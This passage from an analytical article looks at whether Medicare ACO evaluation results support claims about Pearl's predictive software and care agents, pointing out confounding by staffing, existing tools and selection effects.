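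Pearl may not be typical, however. Andreessen Horowitz's Agarwala said in the July announcement that Pearl helps providers succeed through technology "rather than clinical workforce expansion". Many ACOs did add clinical support, and providers told the evaluators that joining the program had given them more access to nurse care managers, pharmacists, social workers and dietitians. If those staff produced much of the average saving, a company that relies mainly on software might not match it. If it did, its own costs would probably be lower, but the evaluation wouldn't show this because it measures Medicare's spending, not what ACOs spend on staff.

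The program's results provide even less evidence about the effect of predictive software. By 2023, two-thirds of ACOs reported that they could find high-risk patients with predictive models, using their own algorithms or a vendor's. Sixty-five percent had real-time alerts for hospital admissions, and 56% had them for emergency visits. These are among the main functions of Pearl's platform, so most of its competitors had something similar. The 2.0% average includes ACOs with and without such tools, and it reflects the combined effects of the tools, new staff, financial bonuses and closer supervision of nursing facility stays.

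Comparing the ACOs that used predictive models with the rest wouldn't show whether the models produced the savings either, because organizations that buy such software may also be larger, better funded or more experienced. The results also predate the Care Orchestration agents that the new financing is meant to expand. Pearl was still developing them in July 2026, a year and a half after the last period the evaluation covers.
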